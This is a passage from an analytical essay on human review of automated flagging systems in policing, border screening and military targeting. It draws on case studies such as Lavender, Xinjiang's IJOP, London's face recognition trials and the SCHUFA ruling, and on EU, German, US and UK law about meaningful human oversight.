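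The obvious objection to requiring an explanation is that police may search more innocent people's homes. If they search 100 homes on the detector's advice, 20 will belong to innocent people. If officers who can explain their suspicions are right only half the time, they would search 50 innocent people's homes, 30 more than with the detector, although they could explain why they chose each one. Brennan-Marquez accepts that accuracy matters, and that automation might in theory be acceptable in the many cases that raise no other concern. But he says we can't be sure in advance which cases those are.

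Another objection seems to me more serious for identifier-only systems, because an explanation is easy to supply afterwards.

Brennan-Marquez discusses Andrew Sokolow, whom drug agents stopped at Honolulu airport. They knew that he had flown for more than 20 hours to spend about two days in Miami, paid for his ticket from a wad of twenty-dollar bills and checked no luggage. He had also seemed nervous, and they thought he was using a false name because his phone number was listed under a different one, which turned out to be his roommate's. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that each fact might be innocent but that together they justified the stop. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, pointed out how many innocent travellers each fact described.

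The agents did find cocaine, and for Brennan-Marquez the case illustrates how courts look for a plausible story that fits all the facts. But an analyst with a name and 20 records could assemble such a story about many people. The analyst might write that Penhallow drives a van alone at night and has met nobody at the port who can vouch for her. A judge could find this a plausible reason for the search, even though the system may have flagged Penhallow for something else entirely. This is another reason for the agency to record why the system flagged each person, and the judge would need to see that record.

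*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a published response, accepts that probable cause involves explanation but objects that the imaginary detector conceals flaws in the argument about machines. Brennan-Marquez described a detector that displays only an address, but a designer could build one that also lists the facts that counted most. With a hundred variables the list would be incomplete, but a judge could still ask about what was on it. His argument is therefore much stronger against outputs given without reasons than against machines in general. He himself says that police may use a tool's output as one fact among others if people can understand it.

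### Treating a flag as a tip

Defenders of identifier-only output can answer that police can look into a tip before anyone explains it, as they do every day with anonymous phone calls. If the analyst must find independent evidence before anybody searches Penhallow's van, the search will rest on that evidence, so it may not matter that the name came without a reason.

This is a good reply, and two Supreme Court cases that Brennan-Marquez cites show what it requires. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three people there, one of them in a plaid shirt. They frisked him and found a gun. The Court held the frisk unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect him apart from the call. Before the frisk, they had confirmed that the caller was describing a real person, but not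 that he was armed. Similarly, border guards who establish that a traveller is the person on the watchlist have not confirmed the suspicion that put him there.

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the Court allowed a stop that also began with an anonymous call. That caller had said when a woman would leave her flat and where she would drive, and officers watched her do much of it before they stopped her. The caller evidently knew something about her plans, which made the claim that she had cocaine easier to believe.

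A bare name contains no details of this kind, so the analyst can't become more confident in the flag by confirming parts of it, as the police did in *White*. She has to rely on the evidence she finds herself, and it has to be quite strong. At the port, where 15 percent of flags are right, she needs evidence about six times as common among smugglers as among innocent drivers to make smuggling as likely as not. On the list of 10,090 names, where 0.9 percent are right, the evidence would have to be 111 times as common. The oddity found somewhere in 20 records was about one and a half times as common.

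The evidence must also be independent of what the system used, which is a problem for the reply. The night crossings that the analyst finds may be the ones the system already counted, just as the Detroit line-up repeated the face search. Somebody who knows what the system used would have to compare her grounds with the system's before the search. A supervisor could do that without showing her the reason, so the rule allows identifier-only output for the analyst but requires the system to keep its reasons.

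The rule also has to cover everything that hurts the person, not just arrests and searches. The Dutch authorities suspended payments before officials reviewed each high-risk application. Chicago's officers visited people at home because of a list that gave the officers no evidence of a crime. Calling the flower wholesaler is much less intrusive, but Penhallow might still lose a customer if the analyst mentions smuggling.

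## Human review under volume and pressure

Finding independent evidence about Ruth Penhallow takes time. Suppose the port has one analyst, who can properly investigate 80 of the month's 400 flagged drivers. Of the drivers she investigates, she keeps 80 percent of the smugglers and clears 80 percent of the innocent, as in the earlier example. The result then depends mostly on what she does with the 320 drivers she has no time to investigate.

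| What she does with unchecked names | People passed on | Smugglers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them on | 343 | 58 | 17% |
| Drops them | 23 | 10 | 41% |

Precision was 15 percent before she started, so if she passes on the unchecked names, a month of work barely changes who gets searched. If she drops them, officers search few innocent drivers, but 50 of the 60 smugglers go unsearched. Either way, if she has to tick a box for each name, the port can claim that a human reviewed every flag.

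### The cost of letting someone go

An analyst without time to check a name will probably pass it on, because that is safer for her. If she drops Penhallow's case and customs officers find cocaine in the van a month later, the file will show that the system flagged Penhallow and the analyst dropped the case. If she passes the name on and the officers find only flowers, Penhallow loses an hour and nobody at the port asks who made the referral.

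An analyst who wants to stay out of trouble will pass on anyone whose chance of being a smuggler is above this limit:

Limit = n ÷ (n + m)

Here n is the trouble a needless search causes her, and m is the trouble a missed smuggler causes her.

Given the port's gains and losses, a search is worthwhile only if the chance of smuggling is above 20 percent, so the analyst should drop an average name unless she finds evidence against the driver. But if a missed smuggler causes her 50 times as much trouble as a needless search, her own threshold is about 2 percent. She will then refer every name for a search unless she finds evidence in the driver's favour that is about nine times as common among innocent drivers as among smugglers.

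This analyst can know that 85 percent of the software's flags are wrong and still pass on nearly all of them, so training her to distrust it would change very little.

The flag also creates much of the risk the officer is avoiding. Nobody blames an officer for failing to pick out a driver the system didn't flag, but once the system has flagged a driver, letting that driver go is a decision that can be traced to a particular officer. This is true whether the system outputs only a name or a written assessment.

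### Twenty seconds a name

The most extreme account of hurried review comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported their account in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It describes a program, also called Lavender, that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. The officers said that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

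According to these officers, the army did not require them to check why the system had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. They knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none.

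Five people could review the whole list in a working week at 20 seconds a name, but would need between three and four years at an hour a name. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there, and checking that each target was male could remove only the women among them. The officers also said that the army usually bombed these targets at home at night, with their families present, so one wrong approval could kill a whole household.

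In this account, officers could look further into a target, but little encouraged them to. One described commanders shouting for more targets. Common Dreams quotes another, identified as B., who recalled doing checks at first but said a human had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". An officer quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* approved dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A colleague who had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 said the machine's coldness made the work easier.

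Senior officers also saw human approval as an obstacle before the war. Abraham reports that in 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name that proposed a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

The Israeli army denied the central claims in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It called the reported system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

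Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the army's account with the officers'. The two conflict less than they seem to about review, because an army can require an independent examination and an officer with dozens of names to clear that day can still spend only 20 seconds on it. They do conflict over what Lavender is. Fortune (2024) summarises the officers as saying that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, which is hard to reconcile with the army's description of it as a mere database. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also treats Lavender as a system that rates people, but draws partly on media reports.

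Outsiders have not been able to confirm the officers' figures, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. The Guardian got the same six officers' testimony from Abraham, so its article adds no new witnesses. The number of people marked, the error rate and the 20 seconds all rest on these unnamed sources. The officers had first-hand experience of such systems and described their own conduct unflatteringly, which makes them more believable but doesn't prove their claims.

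If they are right, the officers worked with little more than a name and could look up the reason but did not have to. Most of the supposed advantages of withholding an assessment still never appeared, because an officer can't form an independent judgment in 20 seconds, whatever is on the screen.

### Xinjiang's missing category

In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined surveillance records and sent local officials lists of people to investigate. According to a leaked bulletin, available in translation as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures in the week of June 19 to 25, 2017.

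| What officials did after checking | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal charges | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The last line is the total minus the other figures. The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if officials had cleared all 419 people in the last line, that would be fewer than one in 58 of those flagged. The prefectures' figures for people flagged add up to 200 more than the stated total, so either the original or the translation contains a mistake, but it is much too small to affect this conclusion.

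"Education and training" meant the region's internment camps. Linguists and other experts verified the leaked documents, according to ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that published them. The Chinese government replied that no such documents or orders existed, and that the centres offered vocational training and let trainees go home regularly.

The bulletin criticized these results, complaining of "mediocre handling", and described people who were difficult to check as "risks within risks". The difficulties included people who had moved away, phones registered under false names and dead people whose documents someone else was using. Most reviewers would see some of these as signs that the system had flagged the wrong person, but the bulletin treated them as reasons to search harder. Local officials had to report where each missing person was and what measures they had taken.

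The instructions described one way for a flagged person to be found blameless. A public official with no problem under the rules still had to explain matters to his employer and write a guarantee. A student was to receive "criticism and education guidance". Zhu Hailun, a senior security official, told local party secretaries and police chiefs in a handwritten note on the document to examine people more intensively and report the results quickly.

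A local official who sent a neighbour to a camp was doing what Zhu asked, but if he released him, he had to justify it to people who already thought the work was too lenient. The platform attached tags to people as well as naming them, and under his instructions the official had to choose a punishment according to how much danger the tags indicated. Without the tags he would have had one less reason to be harsh, but he would still have had to report a result for every name.

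Review failed here because the reviewers' superiors wanted detentions. The bulletin doesn't show how many of the 24,412 had done anything that an ordinary police force would investigate. It also doesn't prove that software caused the detentions, because a government determined to intern people on this scale could have used household registers to find them.

### London's presumption to intervene

When London's Metropolitan Police tried out live face recognition between 2016 and 2019, officers heard at every briefing that human judgment was essential. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six of the ten deployments from the control rooms and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

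1. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist.
2. If a pair of faces scored at least 0.55 for similarity, the system sent an alert with both pictures to officers in a control room, often a van.
3. The officers decided, on the balance of probability, whether the two pictures showed the same person.
4. If they thought so, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

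Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts that could be analysed and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

Officers accepted the first seven facial recognition alerts, and six of those were wrong. Nobody rejected an alert until midway through the third deployment. Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 35, some because the two faces differed in sex or ethnicity. So they did learn, although nobody stopped the people in the rejected alerts to check whether the officers were right. The early briefings can't have helped. Officers heard that an alert alone was never enough, but in one briefing they also heard that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

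Fussey and Murray found that several working habits produced what they call a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the van disagreed about a match, a policy developed of stopping the person. Officers in the van also sometimes radioed a description before they had decided, so that colleagues could find the person in time. Each time, those colleagues tried to stop someone, even if the officers in the van later decided against it.

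Handheld devices made the imbalance worse. At the last deployment, officers on the street received the alerts at the same time as the team in the van. They often overruled the team's decision to leave somebody alone, but never its decision to stop somebody. The devices therefore gave each flagged person two chances of being stopped rather than adding a second check, because either group could decide on a stop and the other could not reliably prevent it.

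Time pressure explains much of this. If the street team stood close to the cameras, the people in the van had only moments to decide, and if the team stood further away, it could lose the person. Radios and tablets also failed. In one case, an officer who couldn't send a description ran after a man himself, and a later comparison of the pictures showed important differences between the two faces.

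The presumption did lead officers to catch people whom a careful review would have missed. In Soho, an officer left the van and stopped a man while his colleagues were concluding that the age difference ruled him out, and the man turned out to be wanted. At the last deployment, street officers decided on five stops themselves, and two of those were also correct. Three of the eight correct matches came from officers who didn't wait for a decision from the van. Officers on the street could compare the picture with the person in front of them, which the officers in the van couldn't do.

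The similarity scores are relevant to whether a reviewer should see more than a name. Fussey and Murray list them for 17 of the 22 stops. All six people who scored 0.61 or higher were correct matches, compared with two of the 11 who scored lower. The sample is tiny, and a cut-off chosen after the results are known always looks better than it will prove in use. But an officer unsure whether two blurred faces matched could have used the score. Without it, the officer would have had only the policy of making a stop when in doubt.

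### Giving way, and missing what is rare

Experiments can measure people's willingness to defer separately from the pressures of a particular job. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which might be right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

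People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the people least familiar with AI had a 19 percent chance of switching, compared with 29 percent for people with moderate familiarity and 22 percent for the most familiar. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to an AI's answer on the harder rounds. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the chance of switching by less than 2 percentage points.

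Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If they are right, a short training course might leave an agency's reviewers with just enough knowledge to be overconfident. But the researchers did not assign people to levels of familiarity, so people in the middle of the curve may also differ from the others in other ways.

Their measure also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many would have been sensible to take advice. But the 23 percent includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to switch, so they must have switched more often than that when it disagreed. The experiment shows how readily people defer on a hard, quick task with nothing at stake, but not how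 many of them deferred wrongly.

Rarity has the opposite effect, making reviewers more likely to miss a target. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) imitated baggage screening by asking people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and about 30 percent when only one display in 100 did. People who rarely found a tool stopped looking sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

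Later research found even larger differences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Some of these misses come from answering too quickly rather than failing to see the target. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, and the participants caught many of their own mistakes. They had fallen into the habit of answering "no" before they registered what they had seen. A chance to correct mistakes can help a reviewer who is able to reopen a file, but it is less useful to an officer whose suspect has already walked out of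 view.

The 10,090 names in the earlier example include 90 real threats, or 0.9 percent, about as rare as the tools in the harder condition. If reviewing names is like searching pictures, a reviewer who clears file after file may start to clear real threats too. The comparison may not hold, because a tool is easy to recognize once seen, but there is no clear line between what is suspicious and what isn't.

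For judgments of that kind, rarity can have the opposite effect. In experiments that David Levari and others published in 2018, people judged whether faces looked threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. Similarly, an analyst who rarely sees a smuggler might start to find an ordinary night crossing suspicious.

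*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the two effects and examines the role of feedback. Feedback matters for real reviewers because many never learn how their cases ended, as staff at Europe's passenger screening units complained. Laboratory findings may not reliably predict how an unfamiliar reviewing job will shift people's judgments, so an agency would have to test its own reviewers with cases whose answers it knows.

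### The moral crumple zone

When one of these reviews goes wrong, investigators look for the person who approved the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, named this problem in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that built it.

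One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in a situation they had hardly practised. Much of the public discussion was about the serious mistakes they made. Elish argues that years of automation had reduced the pilots' routine work, and so their practice, before they suddenly had to take control in an emergency.

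Air defence crews have been in a similar position. Horowitz and Kahn recall two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automation contributed to three deaths. The system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and established practice favoured its automatic settings. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use air defence incidents in the US Army and Navy as one of three case studies, and argue that organisations can reduce such errors through training, design and procedure. Investigators need to examine why the unit expected its crew not to overrule the system, as well as the crew's own decisions.

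The port's analyst would closely fit Elish's description, because she is held responsible for a selection she can't examine. She has time to investigate a fifth of the 400 names but initials all of them. If officers injure an innocent driver during a search, the port can say that she made the decision, and because the system outputs only identifiers, the port has no machine verdict on file to explain.

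However, the idea can excuse too much. Sergeant Kim, who handcuffed Denise Green in San Francisco, had control but didn't use it. He stopped behind her at a red light and could have read her licence plate. A fair inquiry would need to establish what the reviewer could see, how long she had, and what happened to colleagues who said no.

Human reviewers often escape the blame that Elish's account predicts for them. The officers Abraham interviewed described approving strikes in seconds, and he did not report any disciplinary action against them for it. An organisation may not need anyone to take the blame when the victims have no power to complain.

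### When the reviewers said no

In October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school's cameras used gun-detection software from Omnilert, which sent an alert. The district's security staff looked at the picture, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert.

The staff who reviewed the alert had rightly cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, and found no gun. The superintendent later said that the software had worked as intended by raising an alert for humans to check.

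That defence describes the software accurately but leaves out the rest of the system. People pass on a gun alert quickly because nobody wants to be the one who waited. They have no such reason to pass on a cancellation. The principal risked far more by ignoring a real gun than by reporting a false one, and the port's analyst faces a similar imbalance. As in London, a second person with access to the alert could restart what the reviewers had stopped.

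The staff could cancel the alert quickly because they had the picture. If the system had supplied only Allen's name, or only the location of the supposed gun, they would have had to send somebody to look.

Reviewers can also fail by reporting too little. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it judged that the messages did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

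Unlike Abraham's officers, these employees could read the messages, had time, and could argue with one another. The decision depended on the company's standard for calling the police, which worked like a second threshold after the software's. Employees who didn't expect an imminent attack had to decide against calling the police, however worried they were.

The decision looks terrible in hindsight, but the public doesn't know how many other accounts contained similar messages from people who never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, a lower standard would have sent police to thousands of homes over what people had typed. OpenAI said it had to weigh privacy and the distress that unnecessary police visits cause. Its staff also had less to fear from staying silent than a border officer would, because few people outside the company knew it reviewed such messages.

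After the shooting, OpenAI changed its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones. Its reviewers now know what can happen if they don't report an account, and they will probably report more people, including some who were only writing fiction.

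## What the law requires of the person who reviews a match

The port's analyst initials all 400 drivers' names on the list but has time to investigate only 80. Whether officers may search the other 320 drivers depends on the country's rules about human review. These rules mostly concern how the system arrived at a name and what a person has to do before anyone acts on it, and hardly any specify how much the analyst's screen must show.

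### When a flag counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

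The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that had asked for the ruling, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

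This reasoning doesn't require the output to be a number, so it could also apply to a bare flag. If the port's officers search nearly everyone on the list, Penhallow's search follows from the system's selection much as a refusal follows from a low score. The selection would then be the decision, even though her name came with no score or advice. If the analyst drops most names after checking them, as Europe's passenger screening staff do, the analyst makes the decision and the system only prepares it.

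The court's other main reason applies even more closely to identifier-only output. The borrower has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her this information, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't have it. An identifier-only system is designed to withhold the reason from the officer who decides, which creates the same gap the court wanted to close.

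Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the ruling relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. A driver making the same argument would have to show that officers follow nearly every flag, which is difficult if the port doesn't record how often they do.

The GDPR also doesn't apply when police or customs officers process data to investigate crime, which falls under the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The wording is close enough to the GDPR's Article 22 that the reasoning in SCHUFA could well apply, but the court was interpreting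 only the GDPR. It is also unclear what counts as significantly affecting a flagged person. Taking Penhallow's van apart probably would, but a five-minute database search may not.

### What a reviewer of air passengers has to establish

EU law is much more specific about the staff who review flagged air passengers. The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the EU's passenger screening law but interpreted it strictly. The court calls an automatic match a "hit", and it sets these requirements for the human review that follows:

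- Staff must check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the hit is discriminatory.
- Each country must give them clear, objective criteria for doing so, and enough people and resources.
- If the review turns up nothing that amounts to reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the hit on.
- The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful.
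- The police must, where it applies, prefer the reviewer's result to the software's.

In London's face recognition trials, officers who disagreed about a match stopped the person. Under the passenger ruling, a reviewer who finds no grounds for suspicion has to let the passenger go, even if she can't show that the software was wrong. Under the same rule, officers at the port could not use the list alone to justify searching the 320 drivers whose names the analyst had no time to check.

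The court also requires the targeting rules to consider circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. A rule that counted Penhallow's night crossings might also have to count, say, ten years of regular trade with the same wholesaler. This could remove some innocent people from the list before a reviewer sees it, but only if the data includes the facts in their favour.

The court's passage on machine learning comes closest to addressing whether a bare name is enough. The law requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. It added that people may be unable to understand why such a program produced a hit. Human review could then become redundant, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court.

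The first of these reasons may not exclude a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, but the second does apply if nobody can explain the model's hits. The second also counts against hiding a known reason from the reviewer, because she can't check whether a hit is discriminatory without knowing what produced it. The court was less strict about disclosure to passengers, who don't necessarily have to see the criteria during the administrative procedure but must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

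### How Germany's constitutional court grades results

German police law draws the clearest distinction between a match and a judgment. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It combined police databases that included witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents. Police used it in around 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of which were precautionary, meaning they wanted to prevent serious crimes but did not have to point to a specific danger.

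The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that the rules on these precautionary searches were unconstitutional in Hesse and void in Hamburg, which had copied them but never used them. The court reasoned that police need stronger grounds the more a search intrudes on people's control over their personal data. How much a search intrudes depends partly on the kind of result it produces.

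| What the analysis does | How serious the intrusion is |
|---|---|
| Identifies dangerous places, not people | Generally less serious |
| Checks a person's details against stored data | Less serious the simpler the check |
| Evaluates people in ways that go beyond a match | Particularly serious |
| Assesses how dangerous a specific person is | Made markedly worse by the assessment |

The third line covers results about specific people that contain "machine-driven evaluations that go beyond the simple detection of matches" with the search criteria. The police may carry out seriously intrusive analysis only if specific facts point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. To allow analysis earlier than that, a legislature must limit the data and methods in the statute itself and explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

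The port would probably fail if it argued that Penhallow's bare name contains no evaluation and that its list therefore falls under the second line, because its model looks for statistical patterns among people nobody suspected. The court treats a search as more intrusive if it isn't based on known facts, if it draws in people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, or if its connections are hard to scrutinise. Hiding the score doesn't change any of these features. The court accepts that a law can make analysis less intrusive by setting conditions on how the police use the results. The port would therefore do better with a law that prohibited searches without independent evidence than with one that removed the score from the screen.

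Hamburg's legislators had tried to meet such concerns by replacing automated data "analysis" in the draft law with "interpretation", mainly to signal that no intelligent algorithm would evaluate people on its own. The judges found no significant difference between the two terms. They also gave no weight to the fact that the police didn't use everything the law allowed, because they assess a power by what it permits. A port that voluntarily displayed only names would not be treated more favorably for it, since it could turn the scores back on the next day.

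The court left several questions open, including what safeguards the police need for self-learning systems. GFF, the civil rights group behind the original complaints, reports that two more are pending against police laws in Bavaria and Hesse.

### A flag that nobody could verify

The Dutch government used a system called System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which combined records from different agencies and issued "risk reports" that did little more than flag people as worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud. A report didn't take anyone's benefits away, and officials still had to investigate.

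The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the judges were not persuaded that the model had to be secret, and the secrecy made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge the decision to investigate them. The campaign group Privacy First notes that the government did not appeal.

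The judges objected to the legislation behind SyRI and did not hold that every risk model is unlawful. But the human investigation that followed a report did not make up for the secrecy of the selection. An investigator can establish whether somebody is committing fraud without learning whether the system had a fair reason to pick them, so the investigator's review would not help an innocent family that keeps getting investigated.

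### One reviewer or two

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for particular kinds of system. Three of them bear on a flagged person.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | February 2025 |
| Article 14(5) | Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | December 2027 |
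| Article 26(10) | Police need authorisation to search recorded material for a suspect's face, and may not take an adverse decision based solely on the result | December 2027 |

The later date comes from a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they now start on 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. The Act's prohibitions already apply. Some agencies may have longer to comply with the high-risk duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before lawmakers adopted the amendments, gave August 2030 as the expected deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems. In the original Act,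 that extra time was for systems already on the market.

Article 5 appears to prohibit the port's system. Its exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. People must therefore find a reason for suspicion before they consult the machine, whereas the port consults the machine first. The port's best defence may be a passage in the Act's preamble that exempts customs tools that predict where drugs or other illicit goods are, for example from known trafficking routes, without profiling individuals. A model that scores routes and cargo would be fairly safe under this passage, but one that scores Penhallow's travel history is much harder to defend.

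The two-reviewer rule covers only biometric systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition on street cameras. It doesn't cover plate readers or the port's travel patterns. Police, border and immigration agencies, the main users of these systems, are also exempt where a second check would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

A second reviewer helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. If a second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 4 of the 100 will get past both. But if 10 of those 20 are such close lookalikes that everyone confirms them, and the other mistakes are unrelated, about 11 will get past both. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 90 percent of the correct matches, and their mistakes are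 again unrelated, both will confirm only 81 percent.

The Act requires two people to verify the match separately, which should stop the second from copying the first, but both still look at the same two pictures. Robert Williams was arrested in Detroit after a face search and a line-up that relied on the same resemblance, so a second careful look at his face might not have prevented the arrest.

Article 26(10) would also have been of limited use to him. It normally requires police to get authorisation from a judge, or from an authority whose decision a court can review, beforehand or within 48 hours. But police don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search on a picture of someone stealing would probably qualify. The rule against decisions based solely on a match would apply, but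 the police could reply that they also had a line-up.

### American and British rules on face matches

The word "sole" creates the same difficulty in several American states. Washington and Alabama prohibit police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Detroit's detective could have argued that his line-up satisfied such a rule. Maryland's 2024 law is stricter because it requires the additional evidence to be independently obtained, which is closer to the rules Detroit adopted in its settlement.

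In Virginia, by contrast, police may not include a face match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, though a match is admissible if it helps to clear somebody. Officers therefore have to find other evidence. But if that evidence is a witness who picked the suspect out of a line-up, a judge who isn't told about the face search may miss a reason to doubt the identification and think it is stronger than it is.

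Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Similar provisions cover the police.

The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review or list what the reviewer must see. It isn't clear that an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a bare name fails the test, although it is hard to see what she could contribute in that time. Ministers could settle such cases by making regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful. Failing the test also matters less than it used to, because the Act allows many more solely automated decisions as long as there are safeguards. Police can set aside some of those safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if someone reconsiders the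 decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. In Penhallow's case, officers might already have searched her van by then.

Parliament had not passed a law specifically on police face recognition when the Home Office began consulting on one in December 2025. Police had been relying on their common law powers and on general rules on data protection, human rights and equality. In a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

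The police also pointed out in their defence that an officer checked every match before anyone acted. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers. The officer's check did not satisfy the force's duty to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

### Whether the required review is possible

Most of these rules assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them (Green 2022). He also thinks the policies do harm, because they give "a false sense of security", help agencies justify faulty or controversial systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

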